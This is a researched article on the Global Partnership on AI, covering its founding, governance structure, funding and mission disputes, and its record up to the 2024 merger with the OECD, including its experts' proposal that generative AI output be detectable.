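# The debate over the effectiveness of the Global Partnership on AI, from its 2020 launch to its 2024 merger with the OECD's AI work

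## What the Global Partnership on AI was and how it worked

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) was an international body that brought governments and outside experts together to work on the responsible use of AI. Fourteen countries and the European Union launched it on 15 June 2020. Experts from universities, companies, trade unions and civil society carried out its projects in working groups, and a council of member governments decided which went ahead. GPAI could not regulate anyone, and joining it created no legal obligations. In July 2024 it merged with the AI work of the OECD, the Paris-based organisation of 38 mostly rich countries that had hosted its secretariat. The joint body kept the GPAI name.

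Writers disagree about whether GPAI achieved much between its 2020 launch and its 2024 merger with the OECD's AI work, and little has been written on the question. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), by Andrew Wyckoff, is the only full retrospective assessment. Other authors judge GPAI in a sentence or two in work on other subjects. Wyckoff directed the OECD's science, technology and innovation department while GPAI was taking shape, so he knew the founding at first hand, but official documents contradict him on some of the dates.

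### From International Panel to Global Partnership

The idea came out of the G7, the group of seven large, wealthy democracies. On 7 June 2018, shortly before that year's G7 summit, Canada and France called for an "international study group" on AI. In the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), they proposed an independent group of government experts and recognised specialists from science, industry and civil society, supported by a small permanent staff. By December the group had a name, the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, and a mandate. According to the website of the Prime Minister of Canada, the Panel would write reports and assessments at its members' request and look for gaps in other organisations' work.

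The name recalled the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. Wyckoff and Science|Business' launch report, *Global artificial intelligence research council launches*, both describe the Panel as an intended analogue to the IPCC, though neither the 2018 statement nor the mandate mentions it. GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) kept some of this ambition. They commit GPAI to assessing scientific, technical and socio-economic information on AI's effects, along with "options for adaptation and mitigation of potential challenges", a phrase that uses the vocabulary of climate policy.

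In May 2019 the Panel looked close to starting. Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, New Zealand and the European Union had expressed interest, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019), and the two sponsors planned to launch it formally at the G7 summit in Biarritz that August. The United States was the only G7 country that was neither a sponsor nor on the list.

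Accounts of why the United States first refused to join emphasize different reasons. US officials said they had worried in part about a clash with the OECD's AI framework, according to Bloomberg's *U.S. Will Join G-7 AI Pact, Citing Threat From China* (2020). Science|Business attributed the refusal to a fear of rigid standards or regulations that would hamper AI development. The Next Web's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (2020) cited concern about harm to American technology firms, even though the group's recommendations would not be binding. These reasons are compatible, since the OECD had already agreed a non-binding standard that Washington could accept, and a second body might have produced something stricter.

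The United States may not have been the only G7 country to hesitate. *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China*, an Associated Press story carried by The Public's Radio, calls the Trump administration the "lone holdout" among G7 leaders. But in November 2019 a Japanese vice minister told a reporter that Japan was not taking part in the negotiations because the idea was still unclear (*France and Canada move forward with plans for global AI expert council*, Science|Business, 2019).

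The United States changed its position because of concern about China. In late May 2020 Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that the partnership was important as a check on China's approach to AI, and compared it to earlier American efforts to limit Chinese influence over 5G networks. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), an extract from an op-ed published the same week, makes the same argument in the context of the pandemic and uses China's reported colour-coded health scores as its example of what democracies should oppose.

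The G7 science ministers (2020) agreed on 28 May to launch GPAI. Some press reports, including Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020), give that as the launch date. The founding members announced the partnership on 15 June, in the UK Government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

### What American entry changed

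Wyckoff places Canada's G7 presidency in 2017 and France's in 2018. Both dates are a year early. The ministers' declaration of May 2020 refers to "the 2018 and 2019 G7 Presidencies of Canada and France". The error matters mainly because he also ties GPAI's name, its home at the OECD and its foundation on the OECD's principles to American membership, and the order of events bears on that claim.

On 26 August 2019, nine months before the United States joined, the G7 leaders at Biarritz acknowledged "the Global Partnership on AI, an initiative proposed by Canada and France" in their *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019). Wyckoff writes that US membership led to the change of name because the Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC and climate change. Membership came too late to be the cause, but US pressure may well have been, since the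 United States was a party to the Biarritz text.

The choice of host also came early. In the Biarritz text, the G7 welcomed the OECD's willingness to support its AI work, and in October 2019 President Macron announced an OECD secretariat and centres in Paris and Montreal, according to *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, from the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore. By November, Science|Business had described nearly the whole design, including the four working groups and three governing bodies that GPAI would later have. Wyckoff's claim that the United States supported the OECD as host may still be right, but Canada and France had already drawn up that plan.

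His account holds up best on the principles. The declaration that Canada and France published for the Panel in May 2019 listed ten shared values of its own, without reference to the OECD. The founding statement of June 2020 instead takes its values from the OECD's Recommendation on AI. The Americans had feared a conflict with that framework, so building GPAI on it looks like the concession that let them join, though the Biarritz text had already pointed in this direction.

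The Recommendation, which the OECD adopted in May 2019, contains the ten OECD AI Principles. Under five of them, anyone who builds or uses AI should seek benefits for everyone without harming the environment, respect human rights and the rule of law, be transparent about their systems, keep those systems safe and secure throughout their working life, and be accountable for how the systems work.

The other five are advice to governments: invest in research, foster a digital ecosystem, shape an enabling policy environment, prepare workers for change and co-operate across borders. All ten are general. Under the transparency principle, for instance, people harmed by an AI system should be able to challenge its decision, but the principle doesn't specify how. Countries had to endorse these principles to join GPAI, and each expert had to endorse them too.

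### The organs

GPAI's members revised its rules in Tokyo on 22 November 2022. From then on the structure looked like this:

| Body | Who sat in it | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Ministerial Council | Ministers or deputy ministers of all members, once a year | Admitted members; approved yearly themes and new support centres |
| Executive Council | Working-level officials of all members, three times a year | Approved projects and budgets; appointed experts; set up and closed working groups |
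| Steering Committee | Six government representatives and six experts | Turned project proposals into a yearly work plan |
| Multistakeholder Experts Group | All appointed experts | Proposed themes; reviewed outputs; wrote an annual report |
| Working groups | Experts whom the Steering Committee assigned | Proposed and carried out projects |
| Expert Support Centres | Staff in Montreal and Paris, later also Tokyo | Organised the experts' meetings; handled project money and contracts |
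| Secretariat | Staff at the OECD in Paris | Served the two councils and the Steering Committee |

The two councils were formally one body that met at two levels. Three members shared the chair in rotation, and the lead chair normally hosted the annual summit.

GPAI had four working groups. According to its website, the Montreal centre, CEIMIA, supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance, while the centre at Inria, the French national institute for digital research, supported those on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation. The first co-chairs of the responsible AI group included Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian pioneer of deep learning, whom Science|Business called the group's star recruit. The responsible AI group also had a subgroup on the pandemic.

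Experts served as individuals for three-year terms, without pay. According to GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), GPAI had 100 to 150 experts and expected each to give six to eight hours a month. Governments nominated most of the early experts. In 2021 GPAI admitted self-nominated experts for the first time, accepting 15.

The 2022 revision moved some power towards governments. In the 2021 description, a Steering Committee of five government and six non-government members, under a single Council of ministers, developed the work plans and established the working groups. After the revision, the committee could only propose work plans and working groups, and a new Executive Council, which had no expert members, approved them. Ministers already had final authority before the revision, but they met rarely. The officials on the Executive Council met three times a year and could follow the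 work more closely.

### One project, from proposal to publication

Under the 2022 rules, if experts in the data governance group wanted to study how hospitals in different countries could share patient records safely, the study would first have to fit one of the year's themes. The Multistakeholder Experts Group suggested themes, and the member due to chair the Council next drafted a proposal. The Executive Council then settled the proposal, and the ministers approved it.

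The working group then proposed the study as a project. The Steering Committee combined all the groups' proposals into one work plan, and could change a proposal after consulting the group that made it. If a member of the committee objected, a decision needed a two-thirds majority, or eight votes when all twelve seats were filled. Neither the six governments nor the six experts could therefore pass a decision alone, but either side could block one.

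The plan then went to the Executive Council, where only governments decided, again by a two-thirds vote if any member objected. Once they approved the project, the working group chose at least three of its experts to lead it. The support centre organised meetings and could hire researchers or other contractors.

Funding could come from members and outside donors through the centres or, once the Executive Council had written procedures for one, from a common pool of voluntary contributions. A centre had to inform the Executive Council and the Steering Committee in advance of any significant outside collaboration through it. This was the only step at which one government had a veto, since a single member's objection was enough to stop the collaboration.

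Governments had much less say over the text. The working group sent drafts or progress reports to the Executive Council and the Steering Committee for comment only. All the project leads had to approve the final report, and the working group's experts took sole responsibility for it. The Multistakeholder Experts Group reviewed the report before it reached the Council. Ministers there would, in the wording of the rules, welcome and discuss it, but they did not vote on its contents.

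Published reports carried notices stating whose views they represented and that GPAI was separate from the OECD. The experts could include practical recommendations in their reports on applying AI in line with the principles. Ministers could issue their own statement or recommendations based on the hospital study, but were not obliged to. GPAI's terms directed it to focus on the application of AI "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy", and excluded national defence.

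The secretariat prepared the councils' papers and handled procedure, but the rules kept it out of the "technical or substantive aspects" of the experts' work. The OECD did have a standing invitation to each working group, so that the experts would know about its AI work and avoid duplicating it. Two of the main complaints about GPAI later concerned who really held control under this arrangement and whether the money was adequate.

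### Members and dates

Membership figures for GPAI include the European Union, which was a member in its own right. The usual figure from 2022 onwards is 29. Wyckoff writes of "29 countries", but the list in Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* consists of 28 countries and the EU. His figure of 15 founding members also includes the EU, so he is correct that membership nearly doubled, while the number of countries doubled from 14 to 28.

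- **15 June 2020:** GPAI launches with 15 members, made up of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU.
- **4 December 2020:** Brazil, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain join at the first summit, which Canada hosts, according to the Government of Poland's *Poland joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*. That makes 19 members.
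- **11 November 2021:** Ministers and experts meet in Paris. The Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne attends the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Paris Summit* (2021) still counts 18 countries and the EU. With that year's newcomers, among them Belgium, Denmark, Ireland and Israel, the total reaches 25, the figure in OECD's *The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI)*.
- **22 November 2022:** The Council approves the revised rules in Tokyo. Argentina, Senegal, Serbia and Turkey bring the membership to 29.
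- **July 2024:** GPAI and the OECD join their AI work in what they call an integrated partnership. It takes in the OECD's 38 members and the six GPAI countries outside the OECD, 44 countries in all.

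## The argument that GPAI was badly designed: control, money and mission

In his Brookings article, published in September 2024, two months after the merger, Wyckoff traces GPAI's troubles to its design: two countries ran the substantive work, the budget was unreliable, and the participants had different ideas of what GPAI was for. GPAI's own papers support much of this, but they fit less well with his account of the money. They also suggest that the disagreement over the mission was about more than wording.

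Wyckoff ran the OECD directorate responsible for AI from July 2009 to July 2023. According to his CV at Brookings, the directorate had 200 staff and EUR 20 million a year, and hosted GPAI among other bodies. The secretariat was therefore part of his department for GPAI's first three years, and he was well placed to know why people left it. He had left by December 2023, when the hosting agreement expired with no new agreement to replace it.

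The job also gave him a reason to favour the OECD. Many of the faults he finds lie with the centres, which the OECD did not run, and he contrasts GPAI's confusion with the practical work of ONE AI, the OECD expert network under his directorate. He blames unstable funding for the staff turnover problem in the part of GPAI that he hosted. He also gives credit to others, saying that Canada and France nearly doubled the membership, which he calls GPAI's most demonstrable success. Still, much of what he writes about governments' intentions rests on his word.

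### Who ran the experts' work

According to Wyckoff, Canada and France accepted the OECD as host for legal and administrative convenience, but really wanted an independent institution that they would lead. So they placed the working groups and the plenary of all the experts under centres in Montreal and Paris. Neither the other governments nor the OECD had a clear way to contribute to the substance. Members saw the two founders as in control and never felt that GPAI belonged to them.

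The founders publicly justified the centres on grounds of expertise. In June 2020 Canada's industry minister, Navdeep Bains, argued that connecting GPAI to Montreal's AI sector would produce useful research for governments around the world, according to *The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence officially launched*, an announcement by the Montreal research institute Mila. The argument is reasonable, because a centre next to a large research community can find specialists more easily than a small secretariat can.

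Regional ambition also played a part, as Quebec wanted an institution before anyone had settled what GPAI would do. In March 2018, three months before Canada and France proposed their study group, the province offered C$5 million to create an international AI organisation in Montreal or attract one there. The Canadian and Quebec governments announced the centre in September 2019, nine months before GPAI began (Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada, *Le gouvernement du Canada et le gouvernement du Québec annoncent la création*, 2019).

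CEIMIA, the Montreal centre, kept these national aims alongside its international ones. Its *Activity Report* for the year to March 2024 lists showcasing the AI sectors of Quebec and Canada as one of the centre's five strategic objectives, and says that 56% of its projects involved Canadian experts or organisations. The report also counts 203 international partnerships and 54 national ones, so the centre was not working only for Canada. But officials in other countries could reasonably have concluded from its objectives that it was a Canadian institution.

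On paper, the centres had far less power than Wyckoff suggests. The members' own Executive Council approved projects, and under GPAI's 2022 rules it decided which centre supported which working group and gave the centres "substantive guidance and direction". Wyckoff's claim that the OECD had no clear channel is also too strong. The OECD could attend meetings and contribute to agenda items. In 2022 it worked with GPAI's responsible AI experts on a report about AI's environmental footprint, according to 情報通信総合研究所's *GPAI（Global Partnership on AI）関連調査最終報告書* (2023), a study for Japan's economy ministry.

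The centres, though, had the staff and daily contact with experts to run projects, while officials met only a few times a year. In 2021 the centres also ran the competition for self-nominated experts, a task that the 2022 rules moved towards the secretariat.

Wyckoff leaves out the detail that best supports his argument. GPAI's (2024) concept note for the merger describes the hosting agreement as a contract between Canada, France and the OECD. This means that 27 of the 29 members GPAI had by 2022 were not parties to the agreement on which their secretariat depended.

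In November 2022, the experts' top request to GPAI's governing bodies was for closer ties with member governments, 情報通信総合研究所 reports. They asked members to join the groups steering each project, help projects grow, and consider which ones they would adopt themselves. This fits Wyckoff's description of governments that did not feel like owners, although busy ministries might have stayed uninvolved under any structure.

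GPAI did try to spread the work. The 2022 rules let the Executive Council assign projects to national AI institutes, which are public or non-profit research bodies put forward by members. In December 2023 the members approved a third centre, at Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) in Tokyo, to focus on generative AI. Two months earlier, Yoichi Iida, a Japanese official, had argued that the centre would help carry out projects and make GPAI better known, according to Digital Watch's *GPAI* (2023), an automatically generated summary of the session where he spoke.

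From September 2023 the centres also held workshops at which officials and experts planned projects together. The second, in Paris in May 2024, drew about 120 people from 24 countries. CEIMIA's *Rapport d'activités* (2025) counts 14 of these countries as GPAI members, including Chile, which joined only with the merger. Even by that count, fewer than half of the 29 members took part, four years after the launch.

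These changes did not alter the basic arrangement. Each country still paid for its own centre or institute, so a larger share in running GPAI was open mainly to governments that could afford one, such as Japan's. The offer was worth much less to Senegal, a member since 2022.

### Who paid, and for what

Wyckoff argues that the centres also complicated the funding. Governments find it "nearly impossible" to give money to another government, he writes, so the working groups were hard to fund jointly. Paying an international organisation like the OECD is easier, but not everyone had foreseen that the secretariat would need money, and recruiting members had meant promising that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind. Without a dependable budget, he says, the secretariat kept losing staff and GPAI lost its early momentum, though he gives no turnover figures. He recommends that a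 new international body plan on at least USD 5 million to 7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

The documents support his account of the promise. In its November 2021 FAQ, GPAI expected members to fund the secretariat "principally through voluntary financial contributions", and the OECD could accept staff on loan. Both arrangements would encourage turnover, because voluntary funding is a poor basis for long contracts and staff on loan eventually leave.

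Members tightened the rule a year later. The 2022 terms required them to pay equal shares, and to commit each year's share before the year began, unless the Council granted an exception. The Executive Council was also to approve a three-year budget for the secretariat. So by its last year and a half, GPAI had something close to a regular subscription, at least on paper.

The 2024 concept note compares current secretariat contributions of EUR 54,000 with a proposed fee of EUR 20,000 a year for members of the merged body that did not already pay into the OECD's core budget. The note doesn't say that the EUR 54,000 is per member, but the comparison and the equal-shares rule make any other reading unlikely. Under the proposal, the six GPAI countries outside the OECD would pay EUR 120,000 a year in total.

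If all 29 members paid EUR 54,000, the secretariat received EUR 1.57 million a year, or roughly USD 1.7 million at mid-2024 exchange rates. That is between a quarter and a third of Wyckoff's benchmark. At his old directorate's average cost per person, the secretariat's income would have paid for about 16 people.

But his benchmark is for a whole organisation, and the EUR 54,000 went only to the secretariat. The centres had their own funding. Montreal's is the best documented, in the launch announcement, CEIMIA's reports and the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* register.

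| Money for Montreal | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal pledge | Up to C$10 million | Five years | The Montreal centre and GPAI |
| Quebec's grant | C$5 million | Announced in 2018 | An international AI organisation in Montreal |
| Federal contribution on the register | C$8.8 million | July 2020 to September 2025 | Operating costs of setting up a new AI organisation in Montreal |
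| CEIMIA's seed capital | More than C$3.5 million | To March 2024 | Starting projects |
| Additional funding and partnerships | More than C$7.7 million | To March 2024 | GPAI projects and CEIMIA's own |

Adding up the table would count some dollars twice. The C$8.8 million is probably part of the federal pledge because it went to Montréal International, the agency that led the creation of the centre, although the register does not name CEIMIA. The seed capital may have come from the same public money. The pledge was a maximum, not a record of spending, and the last row combines grants with partners' contributions to projects, some of which GPAI did not sponsor.

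France and Japan are even harder to compare. The concept note confirms that they funded their centres directly, and Digital Watch records Iida's offer of money and staff for Tokyo, but neither gives an amount.

Canada and Quebec together pledged up to C$15 million over five years for the Montreal centre, or about USD 2.2 million a year. If the Paris centre cost the same, which is purely an assumption, the two centres and the USD 1.7 million secretariat would together have cost roughly USD 6 million a year, inside Wyckoff's range. The true figure could be well below that, especially in the early years, when GPAI had fewer members and no equal shares.

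But money may have been less scarce than Wyckoff's account implies. GPAI's main weakness was that its members pooled so little of it. They jointly funded a small secretariat, while the two founders separately paid for the centres that organised the experts. In October 2023 Alan Paic, who headed the secretariat, mentioned a pooled fund for projects, but the summary does not give its size, and he said the initial project money came from France and Canada.

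The claim about foreign governments also needs correcting. CEIMIA is a non-profit organisation, and other governments did pay it. By March 2024 it had obtained C$3.3 million from the United Kingdom for work on data justice and data trusts and C$2.1 million for a database to support carbon neutrality, also from the United Kingdom, as well as C$1.5 million from Singapore for a project on privacy-enhancing technologies. In its 2025 report, CEIMIA revised the first figure to C$3.6 million. Wyckoff's point may apply better to the Paris centre, which belongs to a French state institute.

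Foreign governments, however, paid for particular projects. The British database appears to be Weave, a platform with electricity data from more than two million British homes. It may well be useful elsewhere, and CEIMIA reports downloads from more than 40 countries. But a grant like that doesn't pay for secretariat staff or give the other members a say in what to fund next.

### Policy advice or practical tools

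Wyckoff considers the mission the most fundamental problem. Experts joined GPAI believing that they would make policy recommendations and take part in international policymaking. They had some reason to believe this, since the original ambition of 2018 was to guide AI policy, and at the 2019 G7 summit France expected the new body to propose guidelines for developing AI. But the United States and some large European countries insisted from the outset that governments would make policy, in places such as the OECD and the European Commission. GPAI's job was to supply practical tools for carrying out that policy. The experts grew frustrated and, in Wyckoff's view, the governments got few useful tools.

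GPAI's public descriptions encouraged both hopes. In its 2021 FAQ, GPAI described itself as a bridge between theory and practice that would carry out applied projects. It also said it would assess the evidence on AI's effects, "acting as a global reference point for specific AI issues", with annual recommendations from its experts. A university researcher could easily have read this as an invitation to join something like the IPCC. The 2022 terms favoured the governments' position by steering GPAI away from high-level norms and policy, but they also stated that projects should "help inform their policy-making".

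The experts kept giving policy advice. In their report of November 2022, the month the Council approved those terms, they urged governments to invest in institutions that manage and share data, and to consider how data protection law and economic regulation could reflect a broader idea of data rights. They also asked governments to weigh formal AI regulation against industry guidelines, as 情報通信総合研究所 sets out. That last request concerns a central question of AI policy and is hard to describe as a technical tool.

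Other cases are less clear. CEIMIA's list of applied projects includes a framework for comparing countries' AI regulation. Officials could use it as a tool, but someone had to decide which features of a regulation to compare, and those choices favour some policies over others. No mandate could have clearly separated applied work from policy work in projects like this.

Still, clearer drafting would have spared the experts much of their disappointment. If governments were as adamant from the outset as Wyckoff remembers, they could have told each expert before appointment that GPAI would not make policy. The 2021 FAQ, which invited experts to apply, didn't make that clear, and this was an easily avoided mistake.

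The disagreement among governments was harder to fix. Canada and France had proposed a body that would guide policy, while the United States had at first stayed out, partly because it feared what such a body might produce. GPAI's mandate probably had to be somewhat vague to include all three, since one narrow enough to reassure the United States could have defeated the founders' purpose, and one that fully preserved their idea might have kept the United States out.

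The 2022 wording did not end the argument either. According to Digital Watch, in October 2023, when India was about to take over as lead chair, the Indian official Kavita Bhatia wanted GPAI to become a central point of contact for AI information, standards and frameworks. She also wanted it to have an independent identity, like that of the World Health Organization. Such a body would do much more than make tools for carrying out other people's policies.

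When members redesigned GPAI in 2024, they kept both its policy work and its applied projects but separated them. The OECD now coordinates the policy work, which all members must approve by consensus. The centres can run the more exploratory, applied projects under an affiliated brand, outside the common budget. CEIMIA calls this dual approach the partnership's strength. The redesign suggests that loose wording was not the whole problem, since a single clear mandate would have been a simpler fix.

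## The dispute over what GPAI achieved

People who disagree about GPAI's record are often measuring different things. One measure is output, the reports and tools that its experts produced. Another is uptake, whether a government, company or court used that work. A third is authority, whether others treated GPAI as the main source for a reliable account of AI. A body can do well on one measure and badly on the rest, for example by producing careful reports that no ministry reads.

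GPAI's defenders mostly cite what it produced, while its critics mostly write about authority and agreement between governments. Neither side offers much evidence on whether people used GPAI's work, the obvious test for a body that promised to bridge theory and practice.

### What the critics found missing

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) write in *Global AI governance*, published in the journal *International Affairs*, that even in new AI bodies with a narrower membership, like GPAI, "little progress has been made in reaching agreement on meaningful governance initiatives". That sentence is their whole assessment of GPAI's progress, and they cite no source for it. Earlier in the same paragraph, which is about the weakness of voluntary agreements, they report that fewer than a quarter of the countries that adopted UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics had worked with the agency on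 the policy tools it proposed. They give no comparable figure for GPAI.

Their test is closest to uptake, since an agreement is one way governments could act together on GPAI's work. The test is demanding for a body whose rules steered it away from high-level norms, but it isn't unfair, because Canada and France had originally proposed something that would guide policy. The judgement is plausible, though readers have to take it on trust.

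Roberts and colleagues also note, in GPAI's favour, that the G7's Hiroshima Process drew on work from the OECD and GPAI, though they don't specify which work. The process was a 2023 effort to agree on principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.

In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Klein and Patrick (2024) judged GPAI by its authority. They recalled that its founders first envisioned a body like the IPCC, and concluded that GPAI "has not yet achieved an authoritative role". They thought it unlikely to do so soon, partly because members had to endorse the OECD AI Principles, which limited how far it could expand.

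The first half of this is easy to accept. The IPCC has 195 member states and draws on thousands of scientists, while GPAI had 29 members and about 150 part-time experts. The explanation is weaker, because more than 50 countries have agreed to the OECD principles, according to Wyckoff's Brookings article, so GPAI could have grown a good deal without dropping its condition. The principles also may not have been what kept China out, since China belongs to the G20, which had committed itself to principles drawn from the OECD's. The American aim of using GPAI to counter China was probably the bigger obstacle.

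Klein and Patrick count GPAI's research reports among the earlier work that the AI diplomacy of 2023 built on. Wyckoff is harsher about the output and blames GPAI's confused mission for "a dearth of useful outputs", but he doesn't name any report that he found useless.

### What the experts counted

The fullest defence is in GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report*, which the experts wrote for the Tokyo summit of November 2022. Their chair, Joanna Shields, claimed in the foreword that GPAI's projects "produce useful, practical tools". The report reviews each project under the heading "Impact", which it defines as what the project delivered and how it contributed to GPAI's priorities and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. By this definition, a project can have an impact by publishing something on an approved theme, even if nobody uses it.

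The number of projects grew every year. These are the totals in the 2022 report and its successor, GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023):

| Work plan | Responsible AI | Data governance | Future of work | Innovation | Joint projects | Workshop proposals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | – | – | 13 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | – | – | 18 |
| 2024 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 25 |

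(The 2022 report announces 17 projects for 2023, but lists 18.)

These totals mix finished work with work that had barely begun. One of the 13 projects for 2022, on AI in farming, had only "started to compile" a library of resources. Another, a virtual laboratory where workers could try out AI tools, was about to present its first prototype. The 2023 report says the experts "delivered 18 projects" that year, but the next year's plan listed 13 continuing projects. Most of the 18 had therefore produced something but were not finished.

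The 2024 total of 25 projects is an even weaker measure of what GPAI achieved. Twelve of the projects were new, and according to the report, new proposals needed money beyond the annual funding from Canada and France. The report invited members to adopt them. Part of the growth in GPAI's portfolio therefore consisted of projects that the experts were asking governments to fund.

Publications are harder to count, because the total depends on what qualifies as one. By late 2022 the data justice project, which studied how data collection treats different communities, had by itself produced more than 20 items: 12 reports from partner organisations, three guides, two primers, a policy brief, a video and several reference collections. CEIMIA, the Montreal centre, counts only 50 deliverables from 28 projects up to March 2024, and describes 34 of them as applied. Its total includes its own projects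 outside GPAI and excludes the two working groups that the Paris centre supported.

CEIMIA also reports that it met or exceeded its indicators of performance and impact. These include the adoption of its outputs, but also the number of newsletters and social media posts. The data justice campaign consisted of 76 posts on LinkedIn and X, which drew about 24,000 impressions in total. An accounting firm audited CEIMIA's financial statements and gave a clean opinion, but a financial audit doesn't assess whether anyone found the projects useful.

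GPAI's defenders have a fairly strong case on output alone. In about three years, unpaid experts who gave a few hours a month, with small support teams, produced dozens of reports and several working tools. Wyckoff's criticism of a "dearth" is fair only if it means that little of this work was "useful", which depends on who used it.

### The proposal to make AI output detectable

GPAI's best claim to have influenced a law came from a project on a different subject, whether social media platforms' recommendation systems push users towards terrorist and violent extremist material. In 2022 GPAI's social media group was trying to persuade platforms to study this question. According to GPAI's report for that year, the group won support for pilot studies in two international forums on extremist content.

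After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the group turned to AI-generated text and images. In July 2023 it published *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2023). Under this proposal, developers would have to demonstrate a reliable tool for detecting a generative model's output before releasing the model to the public. They would also have to make the tool publicly available. Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell co-wrote the journal version, *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms*, with Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues.

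The proposal puts the duty on developers because they can do things that outsiders can't, such as building a watermark into the output or keeping a private log of everything the model generates. With a log, a detector works much like plagiarism software. Someone submits a text, and the tool searches the log for a match.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act now imposes a similar duty. Providers of generative systems must mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. According to Conventus Law, they must do both to comply. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to meet it. InfoQ reports that major model providers have adopted watermarking in response. If GPAI was responsible for this clause, it was GPAI's most consequential achievement.

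Everyone who claims that it was responsible took part in the work. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) write in *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem* that the proposal "was influential in shaping" new rules in the EU and the United States, along with some allied efforts. In a letter in GPAI's 2023 report, the chair goes further, writing that some of the experts' work had been "incorporated into Executive Orders and AI directives", but doesn't name the orders or the work. None of the passages that Knott and colleagues quote from the Act or President Biden's order mentions GPAI. That proves little either way, since laws rarely credit whoever suggested a clause.

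GPAI's report came out early enough that it could have influenced the Act. Two committees of the European Parliament agreed their negotiating position on 11 May 2023, according to IRIS Merlin, a legal database of the European Audiovisual Observatory. The report appeared two months later, too late to shape that position but well before the provisional deal on the Act in December.

The final Act's preamble lists logging among the acceptable techniques, which also fits the claim, since Knott and colleagues consider logging promising and under-discussed. But they credit the original idea to other researchers, so the EU's drafters could have found it without GPAI.

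The Act is also less strict than the proposal from GPAI's experts, which would have kept a model off the market until its detector worked. The Act requires marking to be reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible", takes cost into account, and exempts tools that merely assist with standard editing. The two are closer on public access, since the EU's code on marking AI content makes broad public availability of detectors the default, as Verfassungsblog (2026) explains, though it warns that a detector becomes easier to evade as more people have it.

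The claim is weaker for the United States. Bengio and Russell gave evidence to a Senate committee in 2023, and Biden's executive order that October asked for a report and guidance on labelling and detecting synthetic content. Knott and colleagues acknowledge that this request placed no legal obligation on companies. Bengio and Russell were also famous enough for the Senate to have invited them even if GPAI had never existed.

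### Fair work, shared data and small firms

Other projects had less ambitious plans for reaching users, and the evidence usually shows no more than a trial or a partnership. The project on fair working conditions is typical. GPAI's experts saw that many organizations had published ethical principles for AI, but that there were no agreed standards for decent work alongside it. In 2022, after a three-way consultation, they published ten principles, which included improving safety, striving for equity and creating lasting jobs.

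As a more useful next step, the experts planned to score organisations against the principles and to study in depth how one partner organisation adopted them. The scoring was to use the method of Fairwork, a foundation that would collaborate on the project. It would have turned a phrase like "strive for equity" into a standard that an employer could fail to meet. GPAI's 2023 report lists the project as continuing into 2024, but doesn't describe any employer changing its practices as a result.

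The data governance group's work came closer to government use. One of its projects concerned privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organisations analyse sensitive data without handing over the underlying records. The experts chose pandemic planning and urban transport as test cases, and Singapore's media and technology regulator joined as a partner. By March 2024 the project had produced what CEIMIA called "an introductory technical demonstration". This was a real product with government backing, but it would count as uptake only once a health ministry or a city routinely relied on the method.

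The group's project on data trusts, in which trustees manage data on behalf of the people it concerns, was further from practical use. The experts reviewed existing law and practice, then explored how a trust might help cyclists in London, small farmers in India and climate migrants in Peru. They then turned to migration around Lake Chad, where Thomas Nkoudou, a researcher from Cameroon, consulted refugees and the organisations that support them. GPAI's 2022 report presents each of these as a success, but names no trust that opened because of the work.

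An online portal for small firms had the widest government trial, with four members testing it: France, Germany, Poland and Singapore. Companies could use it to assess their readiness for AI, read about similar firms and search for suppliers, who had to pass a check that covered ethics. AI Singapore, a national programme, provided technical support. The trial is good evidence that governments found the idea worth trying, but the experts do not report how many firms used the portal or what those firms did differently afterwards.

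In the same report, the experts give four examples of the kind of collaboration with governments they wanted to see more often. Three were with the British government and one was with Singapore's. Together with the portal's trials, that makes five governments out of the 25 members GPAI then had. Others may have taken part less visibly, but the experts had every reason to name their partners, especially as they were asking members in the same report to adopt more projects.

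### The test of 2023

Generative AI gave GPAI a chance to show that governments would turn to it when they needed advice. In a report of November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released, GPAI's experts had warned that large general-purpose models were opaque and hard to control, and could be used for misinformation campaigns and fraud. But none of the 18 projects the report listed for 2023 was specifically about such models.

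Governments did ask GPAI for help. American members requested a quick analysis, so in January 2023 the experts' new chair, Inma Martinez, proposed a meeting where members could question the experts directly. It took place on 15 May. Later that week, the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima and called on GPAI to carry out practical projects on advanced AI, according to GPAI's 2023 report. The G7's call was real recognition of GPAI, and the remark by Roberts and colleagues about the Hiroshima Process supports this view.

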